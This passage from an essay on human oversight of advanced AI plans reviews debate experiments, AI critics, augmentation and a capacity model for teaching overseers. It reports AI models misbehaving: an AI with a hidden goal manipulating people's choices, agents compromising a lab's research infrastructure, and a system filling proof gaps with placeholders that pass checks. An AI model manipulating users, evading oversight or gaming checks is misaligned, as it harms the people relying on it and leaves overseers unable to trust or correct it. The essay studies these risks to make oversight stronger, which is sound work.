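- If B is a similar model that agrees with 95% of A's correct approvals and 80% of its mistaken ones, the estimate should rise only to 78%.

Coady (2006), in *When experts disagree*, argues against Goldman that agreement can be evidence even when it isn't independent. A follower might, for instance, be good at choosing whom to follow. But a copy of an AI doesn't choose its original, so this reason doesn't apply to it. Running an AI several times can catch random slips, but not a mistake it makes every time.

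Credentials also depend on other experts, because someone competent has to award them. If only the AI has a concept, no person can certify that it uses the concept correctly. People can test the AI on questions whose answers they know or will find out, but this gives it a track record rather than a credential.

An expert's interests are often easier for a novice to discover. Goldman cites a 1999 analysis of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies funded by non-profit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those funded by drug companies. An overseer may likewise be able to find out what a developer rewarded an AI for. But if two models had similar training, they may share a bias that comparing their answers won't reveal.

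Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence, because claims that only experts can judge now may become checkable by anyone later. Most people today can't tell whether a predicted solar eclipse in Santa Fe in 2130 will happen, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether it does. If an expert keeps making correct predictions, a novice can conclude that they know something without learning how they know it. This would work for an AI that had already planned many wells. It is less useful for the first plan of its kind, or for harms that take decades to appear. A good record can also make people more likely to believe an AI when it argues for something false, as Jones and colleagues found.

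*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem* doubts that novices can reliably reach better-justified judgements this way, but agrees with Goldman that trying to settle the question themselves is even less promising, because the experts have so much more training. Goldman's problem assumes that the novice has to remain a novice. Teach-then-approve relaxes that assumption, although after a month of lessons the overseer would still have to trust the AI on many points.

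### Debate between AIs

Debate between two equally capable AIs is meant to improve on Goldman's situation by giving each AI a reason to expose the other's mistakes. Geoffrey Irving and colleagues, who proposed the method in 2018, hoped it would be harder to tell a convincing lie than to refute one.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early experiments. In 2022, short debates didn't help people answer difficult questions about a text. In 2024, Khan and colleagues let the debaters read a text that the judges couldn't see. With this setup, debate substantially helped human judges, and making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate. But this experiment tested whether judges could recover facts from a hidden text, and an overseer may instead lack a concept. Later in 2024, Kenton and colleagues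 found that when the debaters had no hidden information, AI judges often did just as well answering the question directly.

Rahman and colleagues tested debate on disputed factual claims in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025). Judges recorded their opinion, questioned the debaters over three rounds and then gave a verdict. Debate worked better than consultancy, in which a single AI argues for an answer that may be wrong.

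Carro and colleagues ran a larger experiment with 507 people. They chose ten subjects in science and technology that most people know little about, such as supersonic aircraft, and made sure that about half the judges started with a false belief about the subject. Each judge chose between two statements, read a debate or a consultancy, and chose again. With debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With consultancy, it went from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident.

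The improvement is encouraging, but 57.6% isn't far above the 50% expected from guessing. With roughly 100 people in each condition, chance could explain the difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy. More confident people were more often right, but a quarter of those who were at least 85% confident after a debate were wrong. Combining several people's answers, with more weight for the confident ones, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Letting judges discuss the debate afterwards didn't help.

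Some judges read a debate and then answered a different question about the same subject. This is closer to a test of teaching, because a concept should carry over to new cases. They were right 58.4% of the time, but the plausible range of 49% to 67% includes the accuracy expected from guessing.

The AI judges in the study show why Goldman's worry about copies matters. Debate helped some models and made others worse, and panels of seven were no more accurate than panels of three. When all seven judges were copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a right answer 16.5% of the time and corrected a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%. Carro and colleagues also gave the judges in the mixed panels different personalities, so it isn't clear which kind of variety helped.

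These debates were about simple factual statements, which Carro and colleagues wrote without expert review. A plan that depends on a new concept would be harder to judge. If one AI said that cracked limestone makes the west well dangerous and the other disagreed, a council that knew nothing about rock would again be judging which AI argued better. Debate and teaching could therefore work well together, with the lessons helping the overseer understand the point the debaters disagree on.

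### Asking good questions

A heated argument in 2000 illustrates what partial understanding can do. Barry Barish, the director of the gravitational-wave project LIGO, told Collins that a 40-metre prototype had reduced noise to the level the project needed. The full-sized detectors would be 100 times longer, and he said the extra length would provide the remaining sensitivity.

Collins asked whether the prototype had used power recycling, a way of getting more light into the detector. Barish said it hadn't, although the larger detectors would need it. Collins then asked whether power recycling could create new kinds of noise. "Of course," Barish replied, but he expected it to be a hard engineering problem, not a fundamental obstacle.

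Collins had found an untested assumption in a plan costing about $100 million, partly by using the arguments of a LIGO scientist who disagreed with Barish. He also knew enough to recognise an evasive answer, and would have noticed if Barish had only repeated that the new detectors would be longer. But he couldn't work out for himself whether the noise would ruin the project. It evidently didn't, since LIGO detected its first gravitational waves in 2015.

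An overseer with a similar level of understanding could send a plan back whenever the AI avoided a question or couldn't support an important assumption. Approving a plan just because the AI had answered every question well would be much riskier. Suppose 20 out of 100 plans are harmful, and the overseer's questions expose 12 of them. If the overseer approves the rest, 8 of the 88 approved plans, or one in 11, will be harmful. That is clearly better than one in five, but still too many for drug trials or power grids, and those eight may be harmful for reasons the overseer doesn't know to ask about.

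## Is it better to strengthen the overseer than to teach?

Better tools, an AI that looks for faults, or even a drug or a brain implant might help an overseer catch some of those eight harmful plans without a longer course. Augmentation like this aims to improve the overseer's performance without teaching the missing concept. It can be much faster than a month of lessons, but the overseer may still be unable to say why a plan is bad.

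### Tools that replace a thought and tools that change it

*Augmenting Human Intellect*, by the computing pioneer Douglas Engelbart (1962), lists four things that extend people's basic abilities: physical objects, the concepts and symbols people think in, methods of working, and training in how to use the other three. Engelbart therefore counted teaching as part of augmentation. He also expected a change in one of the four to affect the rest. For example, he imagined a typewriter that could copy passages from old drafts, and thought its owner would plan and write differently because rearranging ideas had become easy.

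Some tools give people answers without changing how they think. *Using Artificial Intelligence to Augment Human Intelligence* (Carter and Nielsen, 2017) distinguishes between outsourcing a thought to a computer and using the computer to acquire a new way of thinking. Suppose the cholera-era council had a paper strip that turned red in infected water. The councillors could reject the Broad Street pump within a minute, but they would learn nothing about cesspools, so they would still approve a clean well that a new row of privies was about to contaminate.

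A map showing where each well's water came from would take longer to use. But councillors who used it often might start to ask about the water's source even without the map. *Cognitive Artifacts* gives the abacus as an example of a tool that people can internalise like this.

Carter and Nielsen's main example is a tool for designing fonts. Its neural network, trained on more than 50,000 fonts, describes each font with 40 numbers. The tool represents "bold" as the average of the numbers for some bold fonts minus the average for some ordinary ones. Adding this difference to another font's numbers makes that font bolder. When the tool makes a capital A bolder, it also lowers the crossbar, which keeps the space above open. Nobody programmed this rule, and a designer could pick it up by playing with the tool.

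This comes close to teaching a machine's concept, but Carter and Nielsen don't report a test of whether people learn such rules. A tool can also pass on a mistake. In some networks, adding a smile to a face made it look more feminine, because more women than men were smiling in the training photographs.

### What AI critics add

An AI critic gives the overseer a list of possible faults. *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) tested this on summaries of short texts. People found about 50% more flaws with the critic's help. Larger models wrote more helpful critiques, but the models seemed to detect flaws that they didn't describe in their critiques.

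McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, trained a critic on computer programs in which contractors had hidden subtle bugs. The critic caught more of these bugs than paid reviewers, who typically spent about 50 minutes on each program. Reviewers who used the critic were more thorough than reviewers working alone, but no more thorough than the critic by itself. They helped mainly by removing false alarms, because the critic sometimes invented bugs.

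Newer evidence suggests that people can easily stop contributing. *READY or Not* (2026) cites a meta-analysis of 106 studies in which people and AI together did worse, on average, than whichever was better alone. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, collected judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions, such as whether an AI was lying or planning something unsafe. They took the most common answer from each group of three people:

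| | No help | AI suggests three answers | AI splits up the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| All questions answered correctly | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Correct answers where the AI alone was wrong | 36–37% | 20.6% | 21.8% |
| Detailed unsafe plans judged correctly | 89.7% | 81.2% | 84.9% |

When people had help, overall accuracy hardly changed, but they corrected far fewer of the AI's mistakes. They were better at recognising safe plans but let more unsafe ones through, which is the most worrying result for an overseer. The study wasn't a randomised comparison, so differences between the groups may explain part of these results.

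The way an assistant presents its help also matters. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, asked people to check facts in sentences written by an AI. On the sentences that the AI assistant was least sure about, seeing its reasoning and verdicts helped people when it was right and misled them when it was wrong. Seeing only its search results and quotations raised their accuracy from 71.3% to 79.3% when the AI was right, and did not lower it when the AI was wrong. The best system used the AI's verdict when the AI was confident and had people judge the rest with this evidence. It was 91.3% accurate, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone.

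The benefit of assistance disappeared as the participants gained practice. Their unaided accuracy on the full set of sentences rose from 75.1% to 82.7%. The evidence then stopped helping them, and seeing the AI's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence made them less accurate. An assistant that helps a beginner could therefore hinder an overseer who has finished a course.

### Who checks the critic?

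An overseer who can't judge a plan may not be able to judge a criticism of it either. They could ask a second AI to check the criticism, but then they would have to trust the second AI. This regress ends only at a claim the overseer can check, as it often does in programming. If a critic says a program crashes when a file is empty, the reviewer can run it on an empty file. But the council can't check a warning about limestone in the same way.

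Adding more critics doesn't necessarily solve the problem. If three critics each independently find 80% of a plan's faults, together they will miss only 0.8%. But if 10% of the faults depend on a concept that all three lack, or are faults that all three would conceal, they will miss those and 0.8% of the rest, or about 10.7% in total.

AI critics tend to notice the same things more often than human critics do. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (Kim, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), 45 scientists rated 2,960 criticisms of 82 scientific papers. The scientists judged 60.0% of the best AI reviewer's criticisms to be correct, significant and well supported, compared with 48.2% for each paper's top-rated human reviewer. But pairs of AI reviewers overlapped on 21% of their criticisms, and pairs of human reviewers on only 3%.

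People still catch things that AI reviewers miss. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) describes a trial at a large AI conference. Of the organisers and reviewers who answered a survey, 46.6% agreed that the AI review had found problems a person would have struggled to catch, and 49.4% agreed that it had missed points a person would probably have caught. A panel of both people and AIs therefore seems safer than a larger panel of AIs alone.

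A critic can be useful even if it is weaker than the AI it watches. In *LLM Wardens*, Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues (2026) had 120 people make decisions, such as whom to hire, after talking to an AI that sometimes had a hidden goal. When it had one, the AI steered people to its target choice 65.4% of the time. This fell to 30.4% when a weaker AI read the conversation and sent them private warnings. The warnings also made people 8.6 percentage points less likely to reach the right decision with an honest AI.

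That result is encouraging, but manipulation leaves signs in a conversation that a weaker AI can recognise, while a fault that depends on an unfamiliar concept may leave no such signs. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) also cites experiments with four games in which every oversight method worked less well as the supervised AI became stronger. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports no documented case of a leading AI company using scalable oversight methods like these in production.

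### Changing the brain

Drugs have only small effects on healthy people's thinking. In a 2020 meta-analysis, Roberts and colleagues found that a dose of methylphenidate (Ritalin) improved scores on cognitive tests by about 0.21 standard deviations, and modafinil by about 0.12. The larger effect would move an average person to about the 58th percentile. The drugs may not help with harder problems at all. In 2023, Bowman and colleagues gave 40 people stimulants and then asked them to fill a bag with the most valuable combination of items. The participants spent longer and made more moves than they did on a placebo, but their bags were worth less.

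Passing a weak electric current through the scalp doesn't look much better. In 2015, Horvath and colleagues pooled studies of single sessions and found no reliable effect on healthy adults' thinking, though other reviews have found small benefits on some tasks.

Brain–computer interfaces have had more impressive results, but mainly in restoring abilities that people have lost. In 2024, Card and colleagues described an implant that turned a paralysed man's attempted speech into text with about 97% accuracy. A healthy overseer can already speak, so would gain little from such an implant. Other implants send signals into the brain, as cochlear implants do with sound, but sending in a concept would require knowing how that person's brain stores concepts, and nobody knows this.

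Genetic methods might eventually have larger effects. Shulman and Bostrom estimated in 2014 that choosing the most promising of ten embryos could add about 11 IQ points, assuming a nearly perfect way to predict intelligence from genes. With the predictors available in 2019, Karavani and colleagues estimated a gain of about 2.5 points. The child would also need about 20 years to grow up before overseeing AI.

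Eliezer Yudkowsky, who wants a worldwide halt to the development of superhuman AI, has suggested using the time to make people more intelligent, because he doubts today's researchers can make such an AI safe. Critics reply that the halt might have to last for decades, that large genetic changes could have unknown side effects, and that smarter researchers could also build dangerous AI sooner.

Greater intelligence alone also wouldn't give overseers a concept they lack. Hassall, a skilled microscopist, saw the cholera organism without recognising it. More intelligent overseers would probably learn faster, but a developer can already get some of that benefit by choosing people who learn quickly, which helps far more than any known drug.

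### When help gets in the way of learning

Assistance can also stop people from learning what they need to supervise an AI. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) randomly assigned 52 programmers to learn an unfamiliar programming library with or without an AI assistant. The programmers had up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks and then took a quiz without AI. Those who had used the assistant scored about 4 points lower on the 27-point quiz, and they hadn't finished the tasks significantly faster. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors, the skill most like what an overseer does. The unassisted programmers had run into more errors and had to fix them on their own, which probably helped them learn.

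How people used the assistant seemed to matter. The four programmers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while the seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups were tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the more motivated learners may have asked better questions.

Larger trials show a similar pattern. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reviews a trial of 211 people in which access to an assistant raised scores on later unaided tests by 0.27 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked it to explain concepts. In other trials, with 1,222 people in total, assistance lowered later unaided performance by about 0.42 standard deviations, mostly among people who asked for solutions instead of hints.

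Experts who rely on AI may lose skills they already have. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish clinics that had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of patients before the clinics introduced it and in 22.4% afterwards. Other changes at the clinics could have contributed to the drop. One way to limit this loss of skill is to withdraw help gradually as people improve. In *Self++*, Piumsomboon (2026) makes this a principle for designing AI assistants.

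### Choosing between them

Augmentation and teaching have different strengths:

| | Time before it helps | How widely it applies | What the overseer keeps without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool | Minutes to weeks | Any plan the tool suits | Little, unless they have internalised it |
| AI critic | Minutes | Thousands of plans at once | Little, and old skills may fade |
| Drug | About an hour | One person for a few hours | Nothing |
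| Genetic selection | At least 20 years | One person for life | A lasting but uncertain gain in ability |
| Teaching | Hours to years | Any plan that depends on the concept | The concept, if they keep practising |

Critics have a clear advantage when there are many plans. If five overseers each study for 160 hours, they spend 800 hours before they judge anything. That is a lot for one plan, but only eight hours per plan if the same concept helps them judge 100.

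Teaching has the advantage when somebody has to answer for the decision. An overseer who approved a plan because the critic found no faults can't give any other reason for approving it. If the plan goes wrong, people may blame the overseer even though the critic effectively made the decision. The researcher Madeleine Clare Elish calls someone in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. A taught overseer can give reasons that other people can examine, though it would still be unfair to blame them for a danger their teacher left out.

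The two approaches can work well together. Suppose a critic examines the 88 plans that the overseer was about to approve. It criticises all 8 harmful ones, but also 20 of the 80 harmless ones. An overseer who can't judge the criticisms could reject all 28 criticised plans, but would lose a quarter of the good ones. If a lesson lets the overseer recognise 6 of the 8 real faults and 15 of the 20 false alarms, they will approve 75 good plans and 2 harmful ones. About one approved plan in 38 would be harmful, compared with one in 11 without the critic.

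The critic can also show the overseer what to learn next, because a criticism they can't evaluate is a good sign that they lack a concept. The overseer should record a verdict before reading the criticisms, since research that Jain and colleagues cite suggests this reduces over-reliance. An examiner could then compare the overseer's verdicts from before and after reading them. If the overseer keeps dropping correct objections because the critic didn't mention them, they would do better without the critic.

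## Can approval after teaching keep pace with competitive deployment?

Whenever a critic raises a point that the overseers can't evaluate, somebody may have to teach them another concept, and the AI can keep producing plans while they study. Four numbers determine whether the overseers fall behind:

- λ is the number of plans that arrive each week.
- q is the share of those plans that need a concept the overseers haven't learned.
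- τ is the number of weeks it takes to teach a panel one concept.
- N is the number of panels working in parallel.

The load on the panels is λqτ/N. If it is above 1, plans arrive faster than the panels can learn to judge them, and the backlog grows without end.

Suppose 20 plans arrive each week, 10% need a new concept, each concept takes six weeks to teach, and there are ten panels. The load is 20 × 0.1 × 6 / 10 = 1.2. Two plans a week need a lesson, but the panels can finish only 10/6, or about 1.67, lessons a week. The backlog grows by a third of a plan each week, or about 17 plans a year. If only 5% of plans needed a new concept, the load would be 0.6 and the panels would keep up.

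The panels need some spare capacity because plans don't arrive evenly. If plans arrive at random and lessons vary widely in length, the standard queueing formula gives an average wait before a lesson starts of about a day when panels are busy 60% of the time, and about ten weeks when they are busy 95% of the time. Adding panels can remove this wait but doesn't shorten the lesson, so even with 100 panels, every plan that needs a new concept would still take at least six weeks.

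The load depends heavily on who the overseers are. By the earlier estimates, an expert in a related field might need up to 100 hours, or two and a half weeks of full-time study, to learn to apply a concept, which would reduce the load to 0.5. A novice would need at least 600 hours, which would raise it to 3.

The formula also leaves out the time spent judging plans. If a panel spends one working day on each of the 20 plans, this adds 0.4 to the load. If every plan comes back once after revision, judging adds a total of 0.8, raising the load from 1.2 to 2.

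### Reusing concepts

A panel can reuse a concept it has learned, so q should fall over time. Suppose the two plans a week that need an unfamiliar concept each require one chosen at random from the same 100. After a year and 104 such plans, the chance that the next one requires a concept that hasn't come up before is 0.99¹⁰⁴, or about 35%. The share of all plans that need a lesson has then fallen from 10% to 3.5%, and the load from 1.2 to 0.42.

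But this works only if each plan goes to the panel that already knows its concept. With random assignment, each panel would see only about ten of these plans in the year, and q would still be about 9%. Specialised panels avoid this problem, but only one panel then understands each concept, so no other panel can catch its mistakes. Teaching every concept to two panels would double the load to 0.84, which is still manageable.

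The calculation also assumes a fixed stock of 100 concepts. An AI that keeps improving may keep adding to it, in which case q might never fall. Overseers would need some refresher lessons too, because people forget.

### How quickly the work is growing

No one has published figures for λ or q, but AI companies have started to measure how much work their agents do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work. Until June, the agents had done less work in total than the people. A researcher who only checked agents would now have about two and a half hours to check each eight-hour day of agent work.

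People still intervened at least once in over half of the agents' successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Intervening takes researchers' time but keeps them familiar with the work, and they may lose some of that familiarity as agents improve. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that by November, OpenAI's agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, but failed at 75% of complex tasks that involved writing the software that runs finished models.

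Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), published in October, found no significant end-to-end acceleration of AI research and said that people were still involved in the parts AI was automating. A month later, the head of Google DeepMind said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities, according to The News International's *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (2026). Both statements could be true if AI has sped up some steps while slower ones still limit the overall pace.

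There is stronger evidence of acceleration at Anthropic. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises an investigation by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. METR estimated that AI capabilities at Anthropic were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic has said it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues that Anthropic has already met it.

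Faster progress doesn't necessarily mean more plans to approve, but if it doubled λ, the load in the example with q at 5% would rise from 0.6 back to 1.2. In November 2025, Google listed the risk that progress could become too fast for human oversight to respond to. CSET's *When AI Builds AI*, a report on an expert workshop, notes that some observers expect automated research to make it harder for people to understand and control AI, while others see it as a mundane extension of existing software tools.

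### Where review is already the bottleneck

In most sciences, AI has made ideas easier to generate but not much faster to test. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) describes how the microbiologist José Penadés and his team spent most of a decade working out how a family of superbugs spreads antibiotic resistance. When Penadés gave the problem to an AI agent, it returned five possible explanations in two days, with the team's unpublished answer ranked first. But the agent couldn't confirm that answer in a laboratory. Google DeepMind says this gap between proposing and testing is widening in most disciplines.

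Software security already has a backlog of unfixed flaws. In Anthropic's public ledger of software flaws found by its AI, the security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the people who maintain the software. Writing the fixes may not be the main obstacle. On a test described in Berkeley RDI's *Agentic AI Weekly* (2026), the strongest agents produced a working fix about 80% of the time when told where the flaw was. But a fix can pass the tests without being a good one, so people still have to review it. Most of these reviews presumably don't require the reviewer to learn a new concept. If they did, the lessons would make the backlog longer.

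When people can't keep up, they tend to check less. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 experienced developers about how they supervise coding agents. The developers rarely watched the agents work. They found the finished code hard to review because they hadn't written it, and whenever an agent corrected something, they felt they had to review all the code again in case the agent had changed other parts. One developer still read and approved every line, but others took shortcuts, such as trusting any code that passed its tests.

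Another shortcut was to treat the agent's plan as an accurate account of what it had done. This is a particular problem for teach-then-approve, because an overseer could fully understand and approve a plan that the AI then doesn't follow. Most of the developers worked for one company, and habits may have changed since the interviews in mid-2025. But they were heavy users at well-resourced organisations, so they should have found oversight easier than most people would.

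*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who repeatedly have to give an agent permission stop paying attention to what they are permitting. It recommends rotating overseers and training them to notice their own fatigue. This seems sensible, but it would take some panels out of service and so increase the load on the others.

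### Why competitors might skip the lesson

Even a company that could afford the lessons might not want to wait for them. Suppose two companies are about to release rival products that an AI designed, and each can either teach its overseers first or skip the lesson and release six weeks earlier. The table gives invented profits, in millions of dollars, after subtracting the expected cost of accidents:

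| | Company B teaches | Company B skips |
|---|---|---|
| Company A teaches | A earns 50, B earns 50 | A earns 20, B earns 80 |
| Company A skips | A earns 80, B earns 20 | A earns 35, B earns 35 |

A earns more by skipping, whether B teaches (80 instead of 50) or skips (35 instead of 20). The same is true for B, so both skip, and each earns 15 million less than if both had taught. Accidents may also harm people who don't own either company, and the table leaves out most of that harm.

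Either company can keep its approval process and shorten the lesson. In the capacity model, cutting the lesson from six weeks to one day reduces the load from 1.2 to 0.04, which eliminates the backlog. The panels sign the same forms as before, and the company can still say that a person approved every plan. A manager who shortened the lesson a week at a time might never notice when approval became a formality.

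OpenAI's experience in the summer of 2026 provides some evidence on both sides. After discovering in July that agents had compromised its research infrastructure, the company paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy. So a leading developer can stop important work for a while, even with strong competitors. But in August it placed extra restrictions on one class of model, Astra. Over the following week, in the training work it analysed, computing allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59%, while computing for other models rose by 17%, offsetting about 85% of the reduction.

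Something similar could happen if only some plans required a lesson. Developers would have a reason to favour plans that didn't need one, which might be safer. They would also have a reason to describe a plan in familiar terms to make a lesson seem unnecessary. The reported q would then fall, while the overseers understood no more than before. Somebody other than the developer should therefore decide which plans involve a new concept.

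### Reasons the delay may be affordable

Few plans are likely to be both unfamiliar and dangerous. If only a quarter of the plans that need a new concept could do serious harm, and the panels skipped the lesson for the rest, the load in the first example would fall from 1.2 to 0.3. But the dangerous ones can be hard to recognise. A council that believed in bad air would have classed a clear, odourless well as routine. If the people sorting plans mistook one in ten of the roughly 26 unfamiliar and dangerous plans a year for harmless, two or three would go through without a lesson. It would be safer to sort plans by how much damage they could do if the AI were wrong, since people can often judge that without the new concept. For example, the council knows that hundreds of households will drink from the well.

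Long reviews are also normal for some products. The US Food and Drug Administration aims to decide on most new drugs in roughly six months to a year, and regulators often take several years to certify a new type of airliner. Six weeks of lessons would add little to that, and might add nothing if the overseers studied while the tests were running. Google DeepMind points out that even an automated laboratory has to wait for cells to grow. The competitive pressure is therefore strongest for plans that a company can carry out immediately, such as changes to software or to an AI's own training.

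The third reply is that a rule can change the profits in the table. A fine of more than 30 million dollars for skipping the lesson would make teaching the better choice for each company whatever the other did, so neither would have to trust its rival. Some people in the industry want rules of this kind. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has called for companies to slow down voluntarily and for mandatory safety rules.

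But the regulator has to be able to tell which companies skipped the teaching. If it catches only half of them, the fine has to be more than 60 million. Inspecting the paperwork won't help, because a panel's signature looks the same whether or not it learned the concept. Testing the overseers on held-out cases could reveal the difference.

### Do any rules require understanding?

The EU's AI Act comes closest, since it requires human oversight of high-risk AI systems. Mitchell and colleagues explain that overseers must be able to interpret a system's outputs, watch for anomalies, avoid relying on the system too much, and override it. But the requirement is about understanding the AI system, and someone could know its limitations well without understanding the concept behind a particular plan. The act also sets no minimum time for studying a plan. Mitchell and colleagues add that rules like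 these do little to address whether overseers can realistically do what is asked of them at each decision.

Gaube and colleagues offer a stricter standard, judging oversight by whether it makes harm less likely or less severe. In their framework, overseers can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise when to act and have the control to do so. A panel that approved every plan would fail this standard, however good its records were.

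A U.S. executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework under which the government could examine the most capable models for up to 30 days before release. A six-week lesson wouldn't fit in that time unless it started before the company handed over the model. The framework also covers the release of a model, not the plans the model proposes later. As far as outsiders can tell, it doesn't require reviewers to understand what they examine. In early November the administration was still refusing to release information about the framework, so outsiders couldn't check what reviewers had to know.

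Outside reviewers can find weaknesses in a company's safety argument, but their review can take months. METR (2026) used some non-public information to examine Anthropic's argument that its models posed very little catastrophic risk through automating research, and concluded that the company hadn't adequately supported it. Anthropic's report was from February, and METR published its review in May. In three months, the AI in the first example, which produces 20 plans a week, would produce about 260.

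Britain's proposed Manchester Compact could cover competitors in several countries, which a national law can't easily do. The government plans to use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek an agreement on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. The compact is only a proposal, so it doesn't yet give anyone time to review a plan. If countries did promise to keep people in control, they would still have to specify what those people must understand.

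An earlier proposal, from 2024, has the same gap. A group of international scientists called for a ban on any AI improving itself without explicit human approval and assistance. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) points out that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear. A rule could supply those criteria by requiring an independent examiner to test the panel on held-out cases and forbidding the company to act until the panel had passed. The rule would also need a waiting period long enough to teach the panel properly, or companies would press examiners to make the test easier.

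Another approach is to reduce what overseers have to learn. *Automation Without Understanding* (Park, 2026) proposes that when an AI's reasoning has serious consequences, the AI should have to state the claims a decision depends on in a form that a computer can check. Panels could then spend their lessons on the rest of the plan. But the computer's checks can miss gaps in a proof. When one team had an automated system translate the disproof of Erdős's conjecture into Lean, the system filled gaps with placeholders that passed the checks but proved nothing.

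Experts have to catch problems like these, and Park warns that the United States is training fewer experts. Harvard cut its intake of doctoral students by more than half, and George Washington University admitted no new funded doctoral students in mathematics in 2026. Panels would need more than mathematicians, but the same constraint applies to any field where expertise takes years to acquire. A government therefore can't raise N in the few months it can take to pass a rule.
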